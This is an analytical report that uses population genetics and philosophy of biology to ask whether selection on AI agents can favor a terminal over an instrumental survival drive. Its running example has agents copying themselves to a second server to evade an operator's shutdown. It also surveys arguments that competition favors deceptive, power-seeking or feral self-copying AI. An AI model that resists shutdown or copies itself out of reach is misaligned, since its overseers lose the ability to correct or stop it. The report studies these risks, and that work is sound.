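# Whether selection on behavior can distinguish terminal from instrumental survival drives

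## Two reasons an AI agent might avoid being shut down

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way, usually with access to files, software tools or other machines. Operators can shut such an agent down, and some agents, under some conditions, act to prevent it. An agent might do this because it values its own continued existence for its own sake, or only because it needs to keep running to get something else done. The difference matters for predicting what future agents will be like, because developers keep the versions that do well and drop the rest, and users spread what works for them. This selection depends mostly on what agents do, so it seems unable to favor either motive if both lead to the same behavior. This report examines when that is true.

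Suppose two AI agents each reconcile a company's accounts overnight. At eleven o'clock, with the job half done, both read a message from the operator saying that the machine will be shut down at midnight. Both copy themselves to a second server before then and continue the work there, leaving identical activity logs. The first agent copied itself because it wants to go on existing, and it would have wanted that even if there had been no accounts to reconcile. The second did so because the accounts were unfinished.

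The first agent, the terminal agent, has a *terminal survival drive*, a motive to keep existing that does not depend on any further goal. The second, the instrumental agent, has an *instrumental survival drive*, a motive to keep existing only because existing serves some other goal. The two agents are otherwise alike, with the same skills and the same job. The terminal agent can recognize that continuing to exist also helps it do its job, but its motive does not depend on this.

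### What makes a drive instrumental

Philosophers developed this distinction for human motives, mostly while debating whether people ever help others for the others' own sake. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, explains it by treating practical reasoning as a causal process in which a desire and a belief together produce or sustain another desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire can combine with another belief to produce a third desire, and so on until the person acts. Desires produced this way are instrumental. Not all desires can be instrumental, because the chain would then be circular or never start, so some must not depend on other desires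 in this way. Stich calls these "ultimate"; other writers use "final" or "terminal" to mean much the same thing. Stich mentions that some theories of human motivation count the desire for one's own survival as ultimate.

The definition suggests a test, because if an instrumental desire depends on a belief, removing the belief should remove the desire. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, whom Stich quotes, write that instrumental desires "tend to diminish and disappear in the face of negative evidence". If the instrumental agent becomes convinced that a colleague has already finished the accounts, and it has no other work, it no longer has a reason to move to the second server, but the terminal agent still does.

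Stich adds a correction: the test works only if the agent loses the right belief. Suppose the agent tries to copy itself to the second server and fails. It should then give up the belief that copying was a good way to stay on. But it still believes that it must stay on to finish the accounts, so it still has a drive to survive. An observer would be wrong to infer from the change of method that the agent had lost its motive.

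A harder problem is that some belief-like states barely respond to evidence. Stich's example is the grammatical rules that, on Noam Chomsky's theory, underlie a person's speech. A speaker can hold thoroughly wrong opinions about those rules and still follow them. If an agent held the link between running and finishing its task in a similar way, its survival drive would still be instrumental by definition, but it wouldn't lapse when the agent got evidence against that link. The test is therefore more informative when the drive disappears along with the linking belief, since the drive was then very probably instrumental. A drive that persists might be terminal, or it might be instrumental and rest on something the agent can't easily revise.

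For agents that maximize a numerical objective, the distinction has a compact mathematical form. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines a "Type A" agent as one whose policy π (its rule for choosing actions) maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]$$

The term in the sum equals 1 at every time step at which the agent still exists and 0 afterwards, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The agent is therefore maximizing expected future existence and nothing else. A "Type B" agent maximizes

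$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from its task at step t. Existence appears nowhere in this second formula. It matters only because an agent that no longer exists usually collects no more reward.

Type A is an extreme case, an agent that would reconcile accounts only if doing so kept it alive. Altman also builds blends of the two objectives, with a weight α on continued existence. The terminal agent in the accounts example is one of these blends, since it does its job and also places some weight on existing. For the instrumental agent, α is zero.

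### Why most goals give a reason to keep running

The argument that instrumental survival drives should be common goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's standard example, described in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is a machine built to play chess well. It cannot play if it is switched off, which gives it a reason to prevent that. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents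 are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival among these aims because an agent that still exists in the future can often act then to advance its goal.

Bostrom's reasoning also shows where the incentive runs out. It needs a goal that reaches into the future, and it needs the agent's own presence to make a difference. Roughly, the strength of the instrumental reason depends on the gap

$$P(\text{goal achieved} \mid \text{agent keeps running}) - P(\text{goal achieved} \mid \text{agent shuts down})$$

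and on how much the agent cares about the goal. For the half-finished accounts, with nobody else to complete them, the gap is large. If an equally good replacement stands ready to take over at midnight, the gap is about zero, and an instrumental agent that understands this has no reason to resist. (If the shutdown would free resources for the task, the gap is negative and the agent has a reason to switch itself off.)

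All this is a claim about incentives. It does not establish that any particular system notices the incentive or acts on it, and Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, warns against reading it as a prediction that every AI system will protect itself. Bostrom similarly objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He points out that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for many people, yet nobody says that humans have a drive to do it. The word is too well established to avoid, but here it should mean no more than "motive".

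Terminal survival drives need a different origin, since they don't derive from another goal. Bostrom observes that humans seem to place some final value on their own survival, while a designer could build an artificial agent that places none on its own. A digital mind modeled closely on a human brain might inherit the human attitude. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that people might give an AI a self-preservation goal on purpose, either because they would welcome machines replacing humanity or because they want a more human-like AI to talk to. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. It is therefore at least coherent to compare an agent that has a terminal survival drive with an equally capable agent that has an instrumental one.

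### What counts as survival for software

Whether an agent survives a shutdown depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose the server running an agent shuts down, but a second server holds an intact copy of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The agent has ended if it is the running process, but it has survived if it is the weights. One could also identify the agent with a whole line of copies, which survives as long as at least one copy does. Bostrom notes that software can easily switch bodies or duplicate itself, so preserving one particular implementation need not matter much to an agent with instrumental motives. He suggests that for such agents the continuity of their goals might be a key part of what survival means.

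The two agents in the example produce matching logs only because the terminal agent counts a copy as itself. The instrumental agent wants the accounts finished, and a copy with the same goal will finish them just as well. If the terminal agent cared about the running process instead, it would gain nothing by copying itself to another server. It would have tried to keep the first machine running, and the logs would have differed.

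An agent *survives* a round if the selection process copies it into the next round and does not delete it. This is the sense that matters for selection because it determines which agents are present in the next round. An agent can be paused or moved between machines and still survive, but a set of archived weights has not survived if no copy of it enters the next round. From here on, the terminal agent's drive is to survive in this sense. This choice favors the view that the two agents are indistinguishable, because a terminal agent attached to something else, such as its current process, would often reveal the difference in its behavior.

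### What selection needs

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin boiled natural selection down to three conditions, and none of them mentions genes or even living things:

- *Variation.* Individuals differ in phenotype, that is, in their observable characteristics, behavior included.
- *Differences in fitness.* Individuals with different phenotypes leave different numbers of descendants on average.
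- *Inheritance.* Descendants resemble the individuals they come from.

When all three conditions hold, the variants that reproduce more become more common. An AI agent's *fitness* is the expected number of copies it leaves in the next round of selection, counting the agent itself if it is still there.

Inheritance is close to perfect for software, because copying a set of weights copies whatever motives they encode, at least until somebody trains the copy further. A population containing terminal and instrumental agents varies in motive, but a motive enters the phenotype only through something observable, such as an action, a delay, or a higher computing bill. Whether selection can favor either agent therefore depends on whether they differ in fitness, and the argument that it cannot is that they do not. How much is observable also depends on who does the selecting, since people who choose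 which agents to copy may look at traits that make no difference to agents that spread by their own success.

High fitness, which means leaving many descendants, doesn't require a survival drive of either kind. A model that people find useful may be copied thousands of times without having any motive concerning its own existence. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that an organism can be altruistic in the biological sense, lowering its own fitness while raising another's, without having a mind.

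### Two meanings of "distinguish"

Saying that selection on behavior can "distinguish" the two drives might mean that selection makes one drive more common than the other, or that an observer can tell which drive a given agent has. Either can be true without the other, but discussions easily conflate them because identical behavior seems to settle both questions.

Even if researchers could always tell a terminal agent from an instrumental one by reading its weights, selection would favor neither drive if both kinds of agent behaved the same and the process that copies and deletes them responded only to behavior. If terminal agents instead survived threats very slightly more often, watching one agent survive one threat would reveal almost nothing about its motive. But over enough rounds, in a large enough population, terminal agents would still be expected to take over, even if no one had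 ever identified one.

Altman's paper addresses whether an observer can tell the two types of agent apart. It assumes that monitoring behavior from outside cannot reliably do this, and it looks for a difference in statistical structure extracted from records of the agents' actions. Whether or not that method works, the result would not show whether selection favors one drive over the other. This report is about selection, so the observer's question matters here mainly when people do the selecting or when someone wants to test a prediction about selection on real agents.

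### A population of 1,000 agents

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, 500 have a terminal survival drive and 500 have an instrumental one. In every round, each agent faces one shutdown threat and survives it with probability 0.9, regardless of its drive. The selection process deletes the agents that fail, then restores the population to 1,000 by copying randomly chosen survivors. Each copy has the same drive as its original.

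On average 450 agents of each kind come through the threat, 900 altogether, which leaves 100 places to fill. Each survivor therefore keeps its own place and contributes on average 100/900, or one ninth, of an extra copy. An agent at the start of the round has a 0.9 chance of being among the survivors, so its fitness is

$$0.9 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) = 1$$

The sum is the same for terminal and instrumental agents. In the illustrative population, motive varies and is inherited perfectly, but fitness doesn't differ between the two kinds because the set-up gave both the same 0.9.

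Using the same number for both agents is a strong assumption. The number combines how often an agent notices the threat, how quickly it settles on a response, and how often the response works. It would be higher for a terminal agent that reacted a little sooner, and it might also be higher for an instrumental agent that spent less effort on threats irrelevant to its task and so had more left for the relevant ones.

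## The argument that selection cannot favor either agent

The illustrative population simply assumed the same 0.9 chance of survival for both kinds of agent. There is an argument that the two chances have to match, whatever they are:

1. An agent's fitness depends only on how it behaves and on what its behavior costs in time and computing.
2. The terminal agent and the instrumental agent behave in the same way, at the same cost and speed, in every situation the selection process presents.
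3. So the two agents have the same fitness.
4. So the selection coefficient is zero, and selection favors neither agent.

The *selection coefficient*, written s, is the terminal agent's fitness divided by the instrumental agent's, minus one. If terminal agents left 1% more copies per round than instrumental agents, s would be 0.01.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Let b be everything an agent does in the situations it meets, and let c be the resources this takes. Under premise 1, fitness is a function f(b, c), and under premise 2, b and c are the same for both agents. The two agents therefore have the same fitness, however complicated f is, so the ratio of their fitnesses is 1 and s is 0.

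Selection can also act against variance in offspring number. *The natures of selection* describes cases where a variant can become less common because its number of offspring varies more, even though its average is no lower. This kind of selection cannot favor either of two matched agents, because each possible number of copies has the same probability for both.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if selection acts on behavior alone, because a motive can then affect copying only through something observable. The premise fails if the people doing the selecting can read an agent's motives from its weights and act on what they find.

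The argument therefore depends on premise 2. Two agents that satisfy it are *behaviorally equivalent*. We can easily stipulate this for imaginary agents, but whether it holds for two real ones is an empirical question, since an instrumental agent might need extra time or computation to work out why survival matters.

### When the two objectives recommend the same action

We can check premise 2 exactly in simple cases by comparing the formulas for the two agents' objectives. The extreme terminal agent maximizes the discounted number of steps for which it exists, and the instrumental agent maximizes discounted reward. Suppose the task pays a reward of 1 at every step while the agent is running and 0 afterwards. Then $r_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]$, so the two sums are identical, and any policy that is best for one agent is best for the other. If the agents also break ties the same way, they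 will always act alike.

Any positive reward per step would rank the policies the same way. A reward of 5 instead of 1, for example, would multiply every policy's score by five. The sign does matter, because an instrumental agent that loses 1 for every step it runs does best by stopping immediately.

In a task like this the only way to earn more is to last longer. Most real tasks also let an agent earn more or less within a given time, and some may let it earn more by lasting less long. Take a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that runs forever and collects 1 per step gets

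$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10$$

Now give it one additional option, an action that pays R at once and ends the agent. The instrumental agent compares R with 10 and accepts if R is more than 10. The extreme terminal agent compares no further existence, worth 0, with continued existence, worth 10. It refuses however large R is, because R doesn't appear in its objective. (If the step in which it accepts counted as a step of existence, accepting would be worth 1 to it, which is still less than 10.)

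The terminal agent in the accounts example is a blend, with weight α on existing and 1 − α on reward. With both weights at one half, staying is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, and accepting is worth ½ × R. This agent accepts only if R is more than 20. For other weights the threshold is 10/(1 − α):

| Weight α on existing | Agent accepts if R is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (instrumental agent) | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 |
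| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 (extreme terminal agent) | never accepts |

The instrumental agent and the half-and-half agent disagree only about payments between 10 and 20. Both refuse 5 and accept 30. An observer who watches them turn down a hundred offers of 5 cannot tell from this which is which, and a selection process with only such offers gives neither agent an advantage.

Suppose instead that the action yields R but ends the agent only with probability p, and otherwise lets it continue as before. The instrumental agent then accepts if R is above 10p, and the half-and-half agent if R is above 20p. With a 1% risk of ending, a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 can therefore separate the agents just as well as a reward between 10 and 20 for certain deletion.

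There is a general rule behind these numbers. Suppose an action raises an agent's expected discounted reward by G and lowers its expected discounted existence by L. The instrumental agent takes the action whenever G is positive. The blended agent takes it only if (1 − α)G is greater than αL. They therefore disagree exactly when

$$0 < G < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, L$$

In the example where deletion is certain, G is R − 10 and L is 10, which gives the same range of 10 to 20 when α is one half. If the best action for the task is also at least as good for survival as any alternative, the agents have no reason to act differently.

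This also explains why the blended agent is harder to detect. The extreme terminal agent doesn't care whether it reconciles the accounts correctly, since correct and incorrect accounts give it the same chance of survival unless somebody deletes agents for bad work. It could therefore reveal itself in choices that involve no danger. When options have equal survival prospects, a blended agent with any α below 1 ranks them exactly as the instrumental agent does.

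Altman writes that agents of the two types can be behaviorally indistinguishable "in most environments". The calculation suggests that this depends on the environment, since the two objectives don't guarantee it. The agents behave alike when reward is closely tied to staying on, but they can behave differently when the environment sometimes rewards an agent for risking its existence.

### Whether selection presents the difference

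A difference in what two agents would do changes their fitness only if the situation comes up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in each round one agent in 100 in the population of 1,000 gets an offer of 15 for an action that removes it and leaves no copy. The terminal agents are of the half-and-half kind and refuse. The instrumental agents accept. A terminal agent's chance of getting through the round stays at 0.9, while an instrumental agent's falls to 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so

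$$s = \frac{0.9}{0.891} - 1 \approx 0.01$$

If no agent ever gets the offer, s is again zero, even though the agents' dispositions differ as much as before. An offer that first appears in round 101 can separate agents that behaved identically for the first hundred rounds.

The lack of a copy matters here. Suppose instead that the operators restart the highest-earning agents from their saved weights. An agent that takes the offer then loses its current process but still enters the next round, so it has survived in the sense relevant to selection. A terminal agent that understood this would also take the offer, because it would lose nothing it cares about, and the two agents would again behave the same way.

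When the two agents behave differently, selection can favor the instrumental one. Fitness depends on how many copies an agent leaves, and the policy with the best chance of surviving the round doesn't always leave the most. Suppose a risky strategy gives an agent a 60% chance of having three copies in the next round and a 40% chance of having none, while a cautious strategy guarantees exactly one copy. The risky strategy leaves 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 copies on average. If it is also better for the task, the instrumental agent will choose it, but a terminal agent that puts enough weight on surviving the round will choose the cautious one. Then s is negative and selection favors the instrumental agent.

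AI safety research already contains a slightly different version of this reasoning from motive to actions and from actions to copies. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses two steps to predict how strongly selection acts on a "cognitive pattern", roughly a part of an AI that chooses actions. The first step is to work out which actions the pattern would choose. The second is to use a causal graph to trace how far those actions cause the pattern to have influence once developers deploy the AI. As in premise 1, the motive affects the calculation only through the actions it produces.

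The companion post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* applies this argument to a pair of motives similar to those compared here. A "fitness-seeker" wants influence in deployment for its own sake, or wants something closely tied to it, such as reward. A "schemer" wants that influence because it provides long-term power, which it can use for some other goal. "Kludges" pursue a collection of narrower aims that happen to do well in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that produces the expected test answers without solving the problem. According to the post, all the optimal patterns motivate the same behavior.

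The word "optimal" gives premise 2 some support. If selection has already removed every agent that behaves in a noticeably unfit way, the ones left behave about equally well, whatever their motives. But real agents don't choose perfectly, and a terminal drive to get through each round differs slightly from a drive to leave as many copies as possible. Optimality makes near-equality plausible in a long-running process with stable conditions, but it doesn't show that s is exactly zero, and a small difference can matter if selection continues long enough.

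### Selection of a drive and selection for a drive

Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait, which can occur even if the trait didn't cause its own spread. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. In his example, some organisms in a population have hearts, which pump blood and also make thumping noises. Those organisms do better, and some generations later every organism has a heart. Both pumping and thumping have spread, so Sober says there was selection *of* both traits but selection *for* pumping alone.

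He illustrates the same distinction with a toy containing large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. Inside are disks with holes that get smaller toward the bottom, so shaking the toy sends the green balls to the bottom and leaves the red ones at the top. Every ball at the bottom is green, but the toy sorts by size and would have sent the small balls there even if they had been purple.

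Suppose some AI agents in a population avoid shutdown and the others don't care about it, and that all the avoiders happen to have a terminal survival drive. Shutdown threats remove the indifferent agents until every remaining agent has a terminal drive. There has been selection of terminal drives, and someone who saw only the final population could easily conclude that selection favors them over instrumental ones. Testing this would require replacing the terminal drives with instrumental ones while keeping behavior and resource use the same. If the altered agents left just as many copies, there was selection for having a motive that produces avoidance, but not for the motive being terminal.

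The comparison with a heart's thumping is imperfect because thumping is a by-product, whereas the terminal drive causes the agent to copy itself to the second server. A closer comparison would be two heart designs that pump the same amount of blood for the same energy. Selection can strongly favor having a heart without favoring either design. Similarly, a terminal drive can have a large advantage over no drive but no advantage over an instrumental drive.

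Traits can also spread because they are linked to a useful trait. Sober mentions genes with two effects, only one of them beneficial, and "hitchhiking", in which a neutral or even harmful gene spreads because it sits close to a beneficial one on a chromosome. Similarly, if the training that made agents more skilled also gave them a terminal survival drive, the drive would become common along with the skill. This can't happen with the matched pair of agents, which are stipulated to have the same skills, but it could happen in a real population.

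A related idea expresses premise 1 in terms of probability. In *The Levels of Selection*, Brandon (1982) distinguished the level at which selection acts from the units of selection, using a relation called *screening off*. A screens off B from C if, once A is known, learning B makes no difference to the probability of C, while learning A still makes a difference when B is already known. Brandon's main case was that an organism's phenotype screens off its genotype from its reproductive success. If two plants have the same observable characteristics in the same environment, a difference in their genes gives no reason to expect one of them to leave more seeds.

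For the two agents, behavior plays the part of the phenotype and motive the part of the genotype:

$$P(\text{copied} \mid \text{behavior, cost, motive}) = P(\text{copied} \mid \text{behavior, cost})$$

An agent's motive can still help predict whether it will be copied when its behavior is unknown. In the mixed population just described, an agent with a terminal drive is more likely to enter the next round than one with no drive, because it is more likely to avoid shutdown. Once an observer knows what the agent did and what resources it used, knowing its motive does not improve the prediction.

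Philosophers disagree about how much screening off can establish. *Screening-Off and Natural Selection* (1996) discusses Sober's dispute with Brandon and colleagues over the role of screening off in assessing theories of natural selection. One difficulty is that a later link in a causal chain usually screens off an earlier one. The phenotype may therefore screen off the genotype only because it comes later, and not because selection "really" acts at the level of the phenotype. This is a serious problem for a theory of levels of selection, but it matters little here, because premise 1 requires only that motives lead to behavior and that the process copies or deletes agents in response to that behavior.

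### The objection from traits that always occur together

In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) made a much broader claim, that "natural selection cannot distinguish between coextensive phenotypic traits", meaning traits that exactly the same organisms have. If this were right, it might look like a general proof that selection can't distinguish terminal from instrumental drives.

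Sober reconstructs their reasoning as follows. If there is selection for pumping blood and none for thumping, then some statements about what would have happened must be true, for example that if the two traits had occurred separately, pumping would have spread and thumping wouldn't have. Such statements could be true only if natural selection had intentions, as a human breeder does, or if there were laws about which traits it selects for. Natural selection has no mind, and there are no such laws. So there can't be selection for one trait and not the other.

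Sober agrees that selection is mindless and that the claim about hearts implies something about what would have happened, but he rejects the rest of the argument. The argument against laws of selection is that which trait wins depends heavily on context. Sober replies that the gravitational force on the earth also depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, and that this doesn't count against laws of gravity. He also gives an example of a suitable generalization, from the biologist Ronald Fisher's theory of sex ratios. In certain populations where some parents have only sons and others only daughters, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters. This holds for any population that meets the conditions, including ones that have never existed, so it supports claims about what would have happened.

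In a reply to critics for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that the comparison with gravity fails because the law of gravity involves only masses and distances, while a law of fitness would need a separate entry for every kind of creature and environment. That is a reasonable doubt about a single law covering all of evolution, but it is weaker against narrower models such as Fisher's. One narrow generalization is enough to answer the claim that there are none.

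The two sides also disagree about what the book claims. Sober reads it as denying that there is any fact about which of two coextensive traits selection is for. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call this view "preposterous" and say they never held it. They hold that there is a fact about which trait causes reproductive success, and that scientists can often find it by suppressing one trait and not the other. They object that the theory of natural selection can't explain how selection itself would distinguish the two, since selection can only respond to correlations and both traits are equally correlated with fitness.

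Sober answers that no mechanism is needed to tell the traits apart if selection for a trait just is that trait's causing reproductive success. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher gave a similar reply in the *Boston Review*. According to a summary on Knowledge (XXG), a Wikipedia mirror, they held that the distinction is simply a causal one. Dark color helps certain moths reproduce, and that is enough for there to be selection for dark color.

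Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that this definition makes the theory empty. Biologists want to say that selection favored a trait because the trait caused success, but this explains nothing if "selection favored the trait" and "the trait caused success" mean the same thing, just as being a bachelor doesn't explain being an unmarried man. The objection has some force as a point about wording, but biologists can avoid it by explaining why the trait is now common. For example, the claim that dark moths became common because dark color helped moths to reproduce is substantive and could be false.

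None of this proves that selection cannot favor a terminal drive over an instrumental one. Pumping and thumping occur in the same organisms, so any process that keeps one keeps the other. But the two survival drives occur in different agents, so selection can delete one agent and copy the other. If terminal agents survived even slightly more threats, motive would correlate with fitness, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think selection needs only such a correlation. The equivalence argument therefore has to rest on premise 2, the claim that no such correlation exists.

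Their objection does apply to a population in which every agent that avoids shutdown has a terminal drive. Selection within that population can't show whether the drive's being terminal made any difference, because there are no instrumental avoiders to compare. Sober's remedy is to intervene. To separate the effects of two genes that always occur together, geneticists disable one, then the other, then both, and compare the results. A researcher who could build versions of an agent that differed only in the source of their survival drive could make a similar comparison.

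Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini allow an exception for artificial selection, where one can ask the breeders what they were selecting for. Their examples also show that breeders have little control over which other traits come with the ones they want, so knowing a breeder's aim isn't enough to predict those traits. Breeders who wanted better wool, more milk or stronger muscles also got curly tails, floppy ears and piebald coats.

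### What happens when fitness is equal

When s is zero, selection doesn't push the population toward either agent, and it doesn't keep their proportions fixed either. Brandon uses "fitness" for actual reproductive success and "adaptedness" for its expected value. In his terms, the equivalence argument shows that the two agents have equal adaptedness, but their actual success can still differ by chance. *Drift* is the change in a variant's frequency that results from such chance differences.

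A slightly changed version of the illustrative population shows how large the effect is. Each round now fills all 1,000 places from scratch, each with a copy of an agent drawn at random from the previous round, and the same agent can be drawn more than once. With 500 of each kind in one round, the expected number of terminal agents in the next is 500, but the typical deviation is about 16, and the chance of getting exactly 500 is only about 2.5%. If the number is 516, the next round starts from 516, with no tendency to return to 500. Over many rounds the number drifts until one kind has disappeared. From an even split this takes about 1,400 rounds on average, and each kind is equally likely to remain.

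A new variant usually starts as a single agent. Population geneticists have a standard approximation, due to Motoo Kimura, for the chance that a single new variant with selection coefficient s eventually takes over a population of constant size N:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-2Ns}}$$

At s = 0 the formula gives 0/0, but its value approaches 1/N as s approaches zero. This is because the whole population will eventually descend from just one of today's N agents, and when fitness is equal, each agent is equally likely to be that ancestor. The table below gives illustrative values for N = 1,000, along with the chance that terminal agents take over if they start as half the population.

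| s | One new terminal agent among 999 instrumental agents | 500 terminal and 500 instrumental agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | about 0.0011 | about 0.52 |
| 0.002 | about 0.004 | about 0.88 |

Even at s = 0.002, a new terminal agent's line dies out about 996 times in 1,000, usually by chance while it has very few copies. But its chance of taking over is four times the neutral value, and when terminal agents start as half the population, they usually take over with the same small advantage. At s = 0.0001, the results are hard to tell from pure chance.

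Whether drift or selection dominates depends roughly on Ns, the population size multiplied by the selective advantage. Drift dominates when Ns is well below 1, and selection dominates when it is well above 1. If terminal agents have an advantage of 0.0001, it makes little difference in a population of 1,000, where Ns is 0.1. In a population of 100,000, Ns is 10, and terminal agents that started as half the population would almost certainly take over. So "selection favors neither" can be a good approximation for a small population of these agents but a bad one for a large population.

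The amount of chance in the copying also matters. In the original version of the illustrative population, nine in ten agents keep their places each round, so numbers fluctuate less and a given s has more effect. With s = 0.002, a single new terminal agent would take over with a probability of nearly 0.02 instead of 0.004. With s = 0, the probability would still be 0.001, because the argument about a common ancestor doesn't depend on the amount of chance in each round.

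Drift eventually removes one kind of agent, and the outcome then depends on how often the missing kind reappears. If each new copy in a population of N instrumental agents has probability u of being a new terminal variant, about Nu such variants arise per round. When s is zero, each takes over with probability 1/N. Neutral terminal variants therefore take over at a rate of Nu × 1/N = u per round, which equals the probability that a single copy is a new terminal variant and doesn't depend on population size.

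Suppose, again only for illustration, that further training turns three in every 10,000 copies of instrumental agents into terminal agents, and one in every 10,000 copies of terminal agents into instrumental ones. The two flows balance when 3 × (share of instrumental agents) = 1 × (share of terminal agents), so without any selection, 75% of agents are terminal on average. This is the average over a long time or over many populations. At any given moment, a population of 1,000 is likely to be made up mostly of one kind.

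The formula also shows how strong selection must be to outweigh such a difference in rates. At s = 0.0001, a new terminal agent among instrumental ones is about 1.2 times as likely to take over as a new instrumental agent among terminal ones, so instrumental agents would still be more common in the long run if they arose three times as often. At s = 0.002, the factor is about 54, and instrumental agents would have to arise more than 54 times as often to remain more common.

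For real agents, how often each drive arises would depend on developers' training methods and data. If imitating human writing tends to produce agents that value their own existence, terminal drives could be more common even if s is exactly zero. Instrumental drives could be more common, also with s at zero, if developers mostly give agents tasks and no attachment to themselves. We therefore can't infer s from the number of agents with each drive without also knowing how often each drive arises.

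## Who does the selecting and what they can see

The selection coefficient between the same two agents can be zero in one process and large in another. To judge whether a process can separate agents with terminal survival drives from agents with instrumental ones, we need to know what the process copies, who selects, which situations the agents meet, and what the selector observes.

A motive spreads only if the copied part of an agent carries it. Suppose the operator of the accounts agent likes its work and moves its instructions and saved notes into a newer model. A terminal drive that came from a line in the notes would be copied too, but one that came from the old model's weights would not, however well the agent did. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), tools, code and policies as parts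 that can persist. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for many of these parts. Anyone measuring s for a drive would need such records too, because the number of copies of an agent can differ from the number of copies of its drive.

In *human-directed selection*, people decide which agents to copy and which to remove. In *open selection*, nobody chooses, and agents spread or vanish by their own success. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes two existing systems that illustrate the difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Tierra is a closed digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The last row of the table is invented.

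| Process | What it copies | Who decides | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code of coding agents | Software, using tests that people chose | Mostly scores on coding tasks |
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Nobody | Success in getting memory and processing time |
| A company replacing its accounts agents | Weights and instructions | Managers | Error rates, cost, incident reports |

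The situations an agent faces depend partly on its access, since an agent that can't reach a second server never has to choose whether to copy itself there. The selector's observations are the hardest item to determine, and much of the dispute over AI evolution depends on them.

### The dispute over AI evolution

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between countries will favor selfish AI agents. He wrote that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, and that organizations trying to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents, which will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. In one of his examples, an AI that is a nuisance to switch off because daily operations depend on it is more likely to remain in use than one that is simple to deactivate.

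Hendrycks calls behavior "selfish" if it helps an AI's own information spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. So if his argument is right, we can expect agents to keep themselves running, but we can't tell from it whether their reason is terminal or instrumental.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet those conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from reproducing. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. The result of domestication depends on what the breeders want, so it isn't always safe. People also breed fighting dogs, and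 an army could select AI systems for lethality.

They also argue that commercial competition needn't prevent this. Aviation became safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators demanded them. They admit that AI can fail in far more ways than an aircraft or a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list the failures in advance.

They define "selfish" differently from Hendrycks. They count an AI that understands its own situation as selfish to the extent that its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, which is very close to a terminal survival drive. The instrumental agent that copies itself to a second server to finish the accounts could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs. They set aside the argument that most goals give a reason to survive, so their case for domestication applies mainly to terminal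 drives. However, a developer who deletes every agent that resists shutdown would remove agents with terminal drives and agents with instrumental ones.

AI systems "go feral" when they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that long selection of this kind would produce systems that resist being switched off. They add that escaping human control needn't lead to blind selection, because capable AI systems might plan their own successors. That would be neither human-directed nor open selection, and an agent choosing its own successors might know things about its motives that no outside selector could observe.

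In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. These correspond closely to human-directed and open selection. They write that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's programs are an example, and they presumably have no motives at all, so self-serving behavior in an open system is weak evidence of a terminal drive.

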